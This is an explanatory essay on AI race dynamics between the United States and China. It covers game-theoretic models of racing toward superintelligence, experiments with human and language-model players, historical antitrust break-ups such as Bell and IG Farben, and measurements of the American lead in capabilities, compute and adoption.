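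Roussel and colleagues extend this idea to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every economically important field. In their model, each of two states either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be.

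In a simplified calculation, two states are level, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races while its rival pauses is sure to finish first but runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If its rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe victory from 50 to 85 percent. The risk outweighs that gain if the catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good.

In the full model, two evenly matched states both race if they fear defeat more than catastrophe, and both pause if they fear catastrophe enough. Between these cases, both may prefer a joint pause, but each worries about being the only one to stop. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker state races on, because taking the risk is its only chance of winning. This last case matters most for the United States, because a pause could be the leader's best choice and still fail to stop the race.

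Roussel and colleagues take the 15 percent from expert surveys, in which 38 to 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. These answers are guesses about something that has never happened. The paper has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely. Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a stable moratorium currently look limited, but argue that they will widen as governments and the public grow more afraid of a loss of control.

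Tan reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model the race is already under way, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe harms both sides equally whoever causes it. A state that waits suffers the catastrophe anyway if its rival fails, and loses its independence if its rival succeeds. The harm from a catastrophe is therefore the same whether a state deploys or waits, so it does not affect the decision. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which rational players deploy a system even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because the players do not slow down and more of their deployments have a negative expected value. Smaller accidents would not make them stop either.

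This is the 10 percent row of the earlier table, where a firm with a fast rival is no safer for being careful. Tan's result depends on the rival racing in any case. Abraham, Kavner and Moon consider players who have not yet started racing, and a large enough shared loss does deter those players. Tan's proposed remedies also work by undoing the symmetry. Legal liability would make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay more than the other side, and an agreement to share the prize would reduce the penalty for coming second.

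Whether China is already racing in Tan's sense is a factual question. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear intent on a race to superintelligence, and that an American rush to build it could provoke one. If they are right, the United States can still avoid the situation Tan's model describes.

### Adding a Chinese competitor

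American companies compete with one another inside a larger contest with China, but most of these models cover only one of the two races. To extend the two-firm example to both, suppose there are two American firms and one Chinese firm. Each fast firm still adds four points of risk and has 70:30 odds of beating a careful one. The American government values a win by either American firm at 100 and a disaster at −100.

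| American firms | Chinese firm | Chance that an American firm wins, without a disaster | Disaster risk | Value to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 67% | 14% | 43.3 |
| Careful | Fast | 46% | 6% | 37.4 |
| Careful | Careful | 67% | 2% | 63.3 |

Without the Chinese firm, a rule that made both American firms careful would not reduce the country's chance of winning, because an American firm would win anyway. With a fast Chinese firm in the race, the same rule lowers the American chance of winning by about 20 percentage points, and at these values it is not worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile if the government puts the loss from a disaster above about 174, or if China responds by being careful too. Foreign competition therefore weakens the case for restraint at home but does not remove it.

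Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In their pacing outcome, the firm that is behind always develops at top speed, while the leader stops at a chosen distance above the safety threshold and waits, gradually giving up its lead. Both sides may be safer and richer, but a government that values the lead for its own sake would see this as a defeat.

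Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, provided they all published their capability research at once, because none could get ahead. He leaves foreign competitors out of the model but notes that they could read the published research too. Publication, the policy that does most to slow the domestic race, might therefore help China catch up.

Rivalry between states also brings dangers that companies do not face. Rendall and colleagues argue, without a formal model, that an AI race could lead to war. Military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Governments find it harder to measure a rival's AI than to count its missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength, or strike early for fear of falling behind. They add that a race has at most one winner, which need not be the United States. The example above leaves out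 the cost of a war, so it probably understates the value of restraint that China matches.

### People in a race game

All these models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how real people behave. In the study, 340 people recruited online completed the experiment. Each played a company in a technology race against one other person and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round.

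A Safe choice moved the player one step forward and an Unsafe choice one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

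Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent at both 60 and 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that a person's general taste for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, took significantly more risks than the other two.

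The rules help explain why so many people took risks at 90 percent. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always plays Safe wins the whole prize at a 10 percent risk, for an expected 99 units. The best plan is to take slightly more risk than the other player, and if both players try that, they tend to take more and more risk.

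The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that people copied their opponents. In one statistical model, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had just made one. This link was weaker in the analysis they had planned in advance, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. Players who were ahead took fewer risks in some versions of the analysis, but the result was significant only when the researchers accounted for each player's first move. They warn that none of these patterns proves cause and effect.

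### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven commercial language models play the two-player game and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, the human players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was at 17 percent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano at 54 percent and Google's Gemini models at 73 to 83 percent.

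People and models differed more in the variety of their play than in their averages. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven patterns of play, people's games fell into all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. A simulated industry of identical models would therefore show much less variety than a real one.

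The models were also easy to steer. The researchers gave some of them prompts that described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. These models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often with the boldest description than with the most cautious one. People's measured taste for risk had almost no connection with how they played. The models' results may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt more than the effects of competition.

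It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. The researchers checked comprehension in detail on only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It was right 97 percent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 percent when updating the state of the race and 17 percent when working out expected payoffs. Larger models may do better, but a sensible-looking choice doesn't prove that a model understood the race.

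The models did not choose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players rose. GPT-5-nano chose it in 16 percent of rounds with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. These results do not refute Gan's finding that more laboratories mean a faster race, because the payoffs and prompts also changed with the number of players.

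### From the game to companies

The most important difference between the game and frontier AI is that a setback in the game harmed only the winner who had taken the risk. Participants never faced the shared disaster that drives the theoretical models. The game shows that people will accept a danger to themselves in order to win, but it does not test Tan's claim that a danger to everyone would not deter them.

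The setting was also very different from a company's. The participants were strangers who played for about twenty minutes for a few pounds and could not talk to each other. Companies have boards, regulators, reputations and public commitments, and they can make agreements. Some of these differences would make restraint easier, but investors who expect a company to win could make it harder.

The finding that people matched each other's risks is the most likely to hold outside the laboratory, since it fits both the theory and other experiments with repeated games. If companies behave the same way, a race could slow down after a credible sign that a rival is being careful and speed up after a rumour that it is cutting corners. Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to future versions of the game, which would show whether these measures can prevent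 a cycle of matching risks.

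## Historical tests of competition, monopoly and public funding

Governments have weakened dominant companies several times, and economists study these cases to see whether a country's industry then innovates faster, which a laboratory game played for a few pounds cannot show. They treat the cases as natural experiments, meaning events that change conditions for some industries but not for similar ones, for reasons unrelated to what the researchers want to measure.

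The usual method is difference in differences. Suppose a court ruling affects some technical fields, and patents there rise from 100 to 140 a year, while patents in similar fields outside the ruling rise from 100 to 120. Researchers attribute the extra 20 to the ruling, assuming that patents in both groups would otherwise have risen by the same amount. They can check that the groups moved together before the ruling, but cannot observe what would have happened without it.

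### Bell's patents, 1956

In the 1950s AT&T's Bell System owned 85 percent of America's local telephone facilities and nearly all the long-distance ones. It made its own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric, and ran Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three companies. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. Bell kept Western Electric, but it had to license its 7,820 existing patents for free and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

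*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compares 4,533 of those patents with other inventors' patents of the same year, field and citation record. Later inventors had to cite a Bell patent they built on even when it was free, so citations show how much other companies used Bell's technology. In the first five years, citations rose by 17 percent. Start-ups and individual inventors cited Bell 32 percent more, and large, old companies only about 6 percent more. Companies that gained nothing from the decree did not cite Bell more often, which makes it less likely that the rise was a coincidence.

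Citations did not rise in telephone equipment, the market at issue in the lawsuit. Bell's operating companies refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made, so a rival with free use of the patents still had no customers. This finding also appears in the version published in 2020.

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said the lawsuit allowed independent chipmakers "to really get started" in the United States. His recollection fits the data, since the gains came in fields that Bell could not enter. But the case is limited as evidence because Bell lost little by sharing its technology. Regulators set the returns on its telephone business, and the decree barred it from selling most other products. A company that earns its money by selling its technology would lose much more, and might cut its research.

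### The break-up of the Bell System, 1984

The government sued again in 1974, and in January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. They became seven independent "Baby Bells" on January 1, 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The local companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks, and they could now buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

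Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared American inventors' patents in 232 technology groups where Bell had been active with those in 6,144 related groups where it had not. After the breakup was announced, patents in Bell's fields rose by 19 percent relative to the others (95 percent confidence interval: 7 to 31 percent). The increase was about 1,065 patents a year, or 2.6 percent of all patents granted to American inventors. Inventors also tried a wider range of technical approaches. About 63 percent of the extra patents came from companies and inventors that had patented before, and the rest from newcomers.

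Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that after the break-up, Bell's successors filed 24 percent fewer patents than an undivided Bell would have. But they filed about 16 more a year that ranked in the top tenth of their field by later citations, a rise of 37 percent. The estimate compares them with a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, which together had patented at Bell's rate until 1981. The likely reason is Arrow's replacement effect, in which a monopolist has less incentive to develop inventions that would displace its existing business. In 1934, for example, a Bell Labs engineer developed an answering machine, and AT&T's managers kept it secret because they expected customers to telephone less if someone might record them.

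Other changes happened at about the same time, including the introduction of software patents in 1981 and new rules for data services. When Watzinger and Schnitzer left out software and data patents, the increase was still 16 percent. Telecommunications companies also raised their research spending from about 4 to 6 percent of sales, so they were not just patenting more of what they already did. The same method gives a 15 percent rise in oil-related patents after the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911.

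### The break-up of IG Farben, 1952

The Allies broke up IG Farben, Germany's largest chemical company, mainly for reasons other than economic policy, which makes the break-up a cleaner experiment in one respect. IG Farben had supplied the German war effort, used slave labour and built a plant at Auschwitz. It also held 16.5 percent of German inventors' patents in chemistry. By 1952 the Allies had divided it mainly into BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, largely along the borders of the French, British and American occupation zones. The location of its pre-war laboratories therefore determined which fields would have several strong rivals.

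*Competition and Innovation: The Breakup of IG Farben* (Poege, 2022) examines 135 chemical technology classes. It uses shares of patents instead of sales to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration, which is the sum of squared percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. In the quarter of classes that the break-up affected most, the index fell by about 1,200 points on average. Patenting followed similar trends in affected and unaffected classes before the war, but rose much faster in the affected classes after 1952. A 200-point fall in the index was associated with about 77 percent more patents. Companies with no link to IG Farben produced most of the increase, though its successors also patented more. In a 2021 discussion of the paper, the economist Florian Ederer listed new suppliers and lower prices among its findings, and disclosed that he was "incredibly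 biased" in its favour.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Poege cites an early version of the Bell study that estimated the increase at 60 percent, but the 2022 version estimates it at 19 percent. Germany was recovering from bombing, the dismantling of its factories and its division into two states. Poege's result held when he accounted for these, but the successor companies also received free licences to the old company's patents, so his estimate of the split's effect may include some of the licences' effect.

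### Security officials and the rival state

All three interventions took place during the Cold War, and security officials influenced two of them. In the 1950s the Department of Defense lobbied to keep Bell whole, because Bell Labs had helped develop Allied radar and ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The defence secretary wrote that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". In Germany, some American officials wanted to break IG Farben into many small companies. According to Time's *The Heirs of I. G. Farben*, the Western Allies had concluded by 1950 that the Soviet Union was the real enemy, and they accepted large successors to have a strong West German chemical industry.

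Governments had softened the 1952 and 1956 remedies for the sake of the rivalry, so those results cannot show what a harsher remedy would have done. The 1984 case is a better test because William Baxter, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, resisted pressure from the Pentagon and the Reagan administration to settle. Innovation did not slow in any of the three cases, but patents are a poor guide to military strength because they leave out secret work.

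Patents also don't show which country's companies sell the products. AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent in 1996. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and the Finnish company Nokia bought Alcatel-Lucent in 2016. The leading suppliers of mobile networks are now Huawei of China, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia. Supporters of national champions could blame the break-up, but Lucent's decline also followed the telecoms crash of 2001 and heavy lending to customers who could not repay. The case shows that a country can invent more in an industry and still lose its largest manufacturer.

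### Chinese imports and innovation

The growth of Chinese exports after 1990 tested the effect of foreign rather than domestic competition. *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) followed publicly listed American manufacturers from 1991 to 2007. Because American demand could also have increased imports, the study used China's sales to eight other rich countries to isolate the import growth caused by changes in China.

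For each percentage point of an American market that Chinese goods gained, companies in that industry cut research spending by about 1 percent and lost about 0.8 percent of worldwide sales. Their patents fell roughly in proportion to sales, staff and research budgets, so they invented less mainly because they shrank. The damage was greatest among companies that were already less profitable, as the inverted-U theory predicts for companies that have fallen behind.

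The finding that Chinese competition reduced patenting depends on an adjustment for older trends. Patenting in computers and electronics was booming before Chinese imports arrived, and imports then grew fast in that sector. Patenting in chemicals was already stagnant, and imports there grew little. Without the adjustment, Chinese competition appears to have helped invention, at least in the 1990s. Autor and colleagues call the adjustment critical. They found similar results using two changes in trade policy, but a reader who doubts the adjustment has reason to doubt the result.

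In 2016 Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen reported the opposite for Europe, where they found that Chinese competition accounted for up to 30 percent of the rise in patenting, productivity and use of information technology. Campbell and Mau (2021), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, found coding errors in an important check of the patent result. After they corrected the errors, the link between Chinese competition and patents was no longer statistically significant.

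They also objected to the original paper's use of the logarithm of one plus the number of patents. Many companies have no patents in a given year, and zero has no logarithm, so this technique is common. But it distorts comparisons between companies with many patents and companies with few, because the same percentage fall looks smaller for a company with few. In an earlier version, *Trade Induced Technological Change* (2020), Campbell and Mau reported that patents per company in the sample had fallen by 94 percent both for the companies most exposed to China and for those not exposed at all.

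| Company | Patents a year, before and after | Actual change | Change in log(1 + patents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many patents | 10 → 0.6 | −94% | −1.93 |
| Few patents | 0.5 → 0.03 | −94% | −0.38 |

Both companies lost the same share, but the technique makes the one with few patents look as if it held up much better. Campbell and Mau point out that companies competing with China had few patents on average, so the technique could make Chinese competition look like a stimulus to patenting.

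Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2021) replied that the criticism concerned one of nine results. The others covered productivity, information technology and the growth of more advanced companies at the expense of others. Their claim about patents is still in doubt. Campbell wrote in FREE Policy Briefs that a significant increase in European innovation was unlikely but that the question needed more research. Autor and colleagues had suggested that European companies responded differently because they were more evenly matched, but if Campbell and Mau are right, there may be no difference in patenting to explain.

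### Soviet and American computing

People who argue that markets win technological races often cite the Cold War. Soviet computing began well. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev had a working electronic computer by 1951, and his BESM-6 of the late 1960s could perform about a million operations a second. But around that time Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360. When the first copies appeared in the early 1970s, IBM was already selling the System/360's successor. By the 1980s personal computers were common in American offices but rare in Soviet ones.

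Central planning was surely part of the reason. A Soviet factory manager had to meet output targets and could get into trouble for interrupting production to try a new design, while an American customer who disliked a computer could buy another. But the two countries differed in several other ways.

- **Military procurement.** The US Air Force paid IBM to build the computers of its SAGE air defence network, and missile and space programmes bought many of the first integrated circuits. The Soviet military also spent heavily on electronics, so state money alone cannot explain the gap.
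- **Open science.** American universities published much of their early work on computer design, while many Soviet engineers worked in closed institutes.
- **Export restrictions.** From about 1950 the United States and its allies limited sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc.
- **Allied trade.** American companies could sell to Western Europe and Japan and buy from them, which gave them a far larger market.

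The comparison is good evidence against central planning, but it provides little evidence about how much rivalry or regulation a market economy needs. IBM held around 70 percent of the American computer market, and the government pursued an antitrust case against it from 1969. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that the Justice Department dropped that case on the day it announced the Bell settlement. So America's lead over the Soviet Union grew while one company dominated computing and the government was trying to break it up.

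### Public money for chips and neural networks

The transistor came from Bell Labs, a private laboratory funded by a regulated monopoly. Two private companies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, developed the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959. The US government contributed mainly as a customer. According to figures the economist John Tilton published in 1971, it bought every integrated circuit sold in 1962, when the average price was $50. By 1968 its share was 37 percent and the price was $2.33. Military buyers paid for early chips that were too expensive for anyone else, and manufacturers learned to make them cheaply. Military contracts also often required a second supplier for each chip, which created competition.

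The type of contract a government uses also affects how efficiently companies produce. In *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?*, Streb compared the German and American synthetic rubber programmes around the Second World War. Natural rubber was so cheap that companies would not make the synthetic kind without guaranteed prices and sales. IG Farben, which sold at fixed prices and so kept whatever it saved, improved its efficiency more than American companies whose contracts repaid their costs and added a fee.

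Public money also supported neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, long before they were profitable. The US Navy funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s, and Canadian research grants supported Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto when most computer scientists had lost interest. Companies contributed to the early research too. Watzinger and Schnitzer count Yann LeCun's Turing Award for neural networks among the prizes for work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990.

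The usual reply is that companies turned this research into useful products. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a network trained on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. In 2017 Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and companies paid for the enormous training runs that followed. But this does not show that companies would have funded the decades of unprofitable work that came before. Under Arrow's theory, they would have had little reason to.

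### How closely these cases resemble frontier AI

The 1984 break-up of Bell is the closest structural parallel to AI. Bell controlled local networks that its rivals needed, and frontier AI developers similarly depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia sells most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computing time and also develop their own models. The Bell result suggests that innovation would benefit if such suppliers had to treat competing AI developers equally. But Bell's local networks already existed when the court separated them, while AI data centres need huge new investment every year. Suppliers might build less if they expected a court to limit their profits.

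IG Farben is a weaker parallel to frontier AI. Its successors inherited complete laboratories and factories, and could compete almost at once. An AI company's computing power, by contrast, is most useful when it is all available for one model. If a court split a developer into three equal parts, each would have a third of the chips, and none could train as large a model as the original company could.

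The 1956 decree is most like a requirement to publish models or research. Free patents helped start-ups because using them cost little, and a start-up can likewise run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, without paying to train it. But such a requirement would also help Chinese companies, just as American licensing helped Japanese ones. Sony built its early business on a transistor licence from Western Electric, which helped Japan, an American ally, become a competitor to the United States.

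The import studies come from manufacturing, where Chinese companies mostly competed on price. Open-weight Chinese models also put pressure on prices, so the American evidence on shrinking research budgets is relevant, especially for smaller developers.

The largest difference is time. The Justice Department filed its second case against Bell in 1974, and the break-up took effect ten years later. In Germany, the extra patents built up gradually over the decade after 1952. If the American lead in AI is about eight months, a remedy that made American AI stronger over ten years could still erase that lead in the first year. None of these studies measured how much an ongoing lawsuit distracts a company.

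## Measuring the American lead and what accounts for it

Economists were able to compare the telephone and chemical industries before and after a break-up. Nobody has broken up the AI industry, so researchers have to rely on measurements of the present market. These cover how much rivalry there is, how far ahead the American companies are, and what besides rivalry might explain their lead.

### Concentration by layer

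The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which Poege used for chemical patents, can also measure concentration in AI. It is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares, so five companies with 20 percent each give 5 × 20² = 2,000. If one of them grows to 60 percent and the others shrink to 10 percent each, the index rises to 60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000, although there are still five companies. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same figure, which here falls from 5 to 2.5. American competition agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

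Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, calculated the index for each layer of the AI supply chain in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working paper with figures from July 2026.

| Layer | Largest suppliers | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | Largest provider has 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Top three have 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
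| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three has about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC has 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML has 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, packaging joins the two, and lithography machines print the circuits. Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips, but one company sells about 86 percent of them, and the square of that share alone would add about 7,400 to the index. Most public debate about competition is about model developers, but the near-monopolies are among their suppliers. One of those suppliers is Dutch and another is Taiwanese, so American antitrust law can do little about them.

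The figure for models is the least reliable in the table. It comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send requests to many models, and it leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly. Chinese models handled about 66 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026. But according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode whose presenter favours slowing AI development if safety requires it, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If those eight companies were the whole market, and OpenAI and Anthropic were the same size, each of the two would have about 45 percent and the index would exceed 4,100. Including Google and other developers would lower the index, but probably not to 1,150.

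### Changes at the top, and falling prices

Concentration is an indirect measure of rivalry, because a company can win a large share by being better and lose it the next year. A more direct sign is how often the lead passes from one company to another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch's records, OpenAI held first place at the end of 2024 with o1, lost it to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and regained it in April with o3. In November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released five days earlier.

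First place therefore changed hands at least three times in eight months. Chance may explain some of this, since the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 159.4, and the range for the GPT-5.2 model OpenAI released in December overlaps most of it. But two companies whose best models are this hard to tell apart are close to being level competitors in the inverted-U theory's sense.

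The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older type. The faster growth began with OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Rivalry may explain the faster growth, but so may the new technique, since a new technique can speed up an industry whatever its structure.

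OpenAI's earlier price cuts and the lower prices of open-weight models both suggest that prices have also fallen quickly. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a September 2026 study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. On one index, the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model and cost 60 percent as much. It scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and cost 30 percent as much. Mozilla estimates that open models match closed ones after about 4.4 months, so a customer who can wait that long for a given capability might pay 40 to 70 percent less.

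These are list prices from companies that run the models for customers. Few customers could run the largest open models themselves, and the best one that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. Lower prices also don't prove strong competition, since aluminium prices fell under a single American seller.

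### How many months

In data running to December 2025, Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. It measures the lag by finding when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 144.0. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on December 1, so DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

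The measured lead depends a little on the starting point. As the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst can count from the American model just below the Chinese one, from the one just above it, or between smooth curves fitted to both sets of scores. Counting from OpenAI's o3, the next American model above DeepSeek-V3.2, gives a lead of seven and a half months. The uncertainty of the scores matters more. Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025 was about four months behind, but the range around its score covers more than five months of progress at the frontier's usual rate, so one good or bad test result can look like a change in the lead.

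Several organisations have published newer measurements. The US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to Inc. Russia. Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on the LiveBench test, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Barry measured hacking and security skills for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gave an overall estimate in December 2026 in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

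| Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, all capabilities | about 8 months |
| From January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, Epoch AI's index | 4 months on average |
| September 2026 | Open and closed models, by length of task (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's model, LiveBench | 3% of the score |
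| By November 2026 | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and closed models on cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Chinese and American models, ChinaTalk's estimate | 6–7 months |

The four-month estimates compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Most of the best open models are Chinese, but some American companies publish open models, and some Chinese companies sell closed ones. Epoch AI puts the open-weight gap at eight index points. If closed models gained eight points in four months, they were improving much faster than their average rate, so the lag in months may look small just after a jump in closed models' scores.

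A gap in percent is harder still to interpret, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, and the gap can shrink while the lag in months stays the same. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's gap at 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent in October, which may overstate how fast China caught up. On LiveBench, DeepSeek scored 81.1 out of 100 and Anthropic's model 83.4, so DeepSeek still missed about a seventh more points (18.9 against 16.6). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns against using one set of tests for models of every period, because each test is a product of its time.

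Counting models is a worse way to measure the American lead than scoring them. Stanford's AI Index, as Caixin Global (2026) reported it, lists 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. Epoch AI's list, which Akimitsu uses, has 68 American frontier models and 79 Chinese ones for 2025. The two lists evidently have different standards for inclusion.

A lag of six to eight months at public release fits most of the evidence from 2026. The lag inside the companies is probably longer, because American developers often hold their best models for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk article adds two months for this. The gap may also be growing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) forecast in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months as export controls and efforts to stop the copying of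 American models take effect.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, doubts that a lead of a few months matters to most users. In an interview in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, he said that the race has no finish line. He compared improvements in models to raising a car's top speed from 300 to 500 miles an hour, which matters to racing drivers but not to most people, who need only 100. He thinks the best model matters for cybersecurity and some advanced research, but that a shrinking share of customers will need it.

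Spending is evidence against the strongest version of this view. Closed models took 96 percent of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, even though cheaper open ones were available, so customers did pay for quality. Furman's exceptions also include cybersecurity, which governments worry about most, so a lead could matter a great deal to an army even if it means little to most businesses.

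### Adoption and supply chains

The country with the best models does not necessarily use AI the most. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, collects several surveys of AI use. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent in China. Because China's population is much larger, that would still mean about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. A McKinsey survey from March 2025 found nearly equal use, at 57 percent in North America and 56 percent in Greater China.

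The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) claims that China may already be years ahead in putting AI to use in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals, but an article on the Azerbaijani news site Minval argues that the United States has the decisive advantage. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times the size of China's. About 95 percent of American doctors keep electronic records, while many small Chinese hospitals that tried DeepSeek had no system that could supply it with patient data.

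This is evidence of readiness to use AI more than of actual use. It fits an older argument by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom The Wire China interviewed, that the United States is better than China at spreading new technologies through its economy. Neither the Stimson claim nor Minval's includes a direct measurement of how much AI changes output in each country. The safest reading is that Americans are at least as likely to use AI, China has more users, and China leads in some industrial uses. Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

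Each side controls supplies that the other needs. American companies design the best AI chips, and companies in allied countries make the machines, memory and packaging. China produces 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, and processes 90 percent of its rare earths. It restricted gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu points out that such minerals make up a tiny share of a chip's cost, so a chipmaker would hardly notice a higher price but could not make the chip without them.

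JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) combines these measures in a scorecard and concludes that the American lead is real but "narrower, more contested, and more fragile" than people commonly believe. The bank rates hardware as the clearest American advantage and energy as a growing Chinese one. The ratings are its analysts' judgements, as they acknowledge.

### Compute and capital

Compute is the best-documented difference between the United States and China. According to an essay in Foreign Affairs, American companies have about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies have about 10 percent. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, puts the American share of high-end compute at about 74 percent. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compared only the leading developers and found that the American ones have about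 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.

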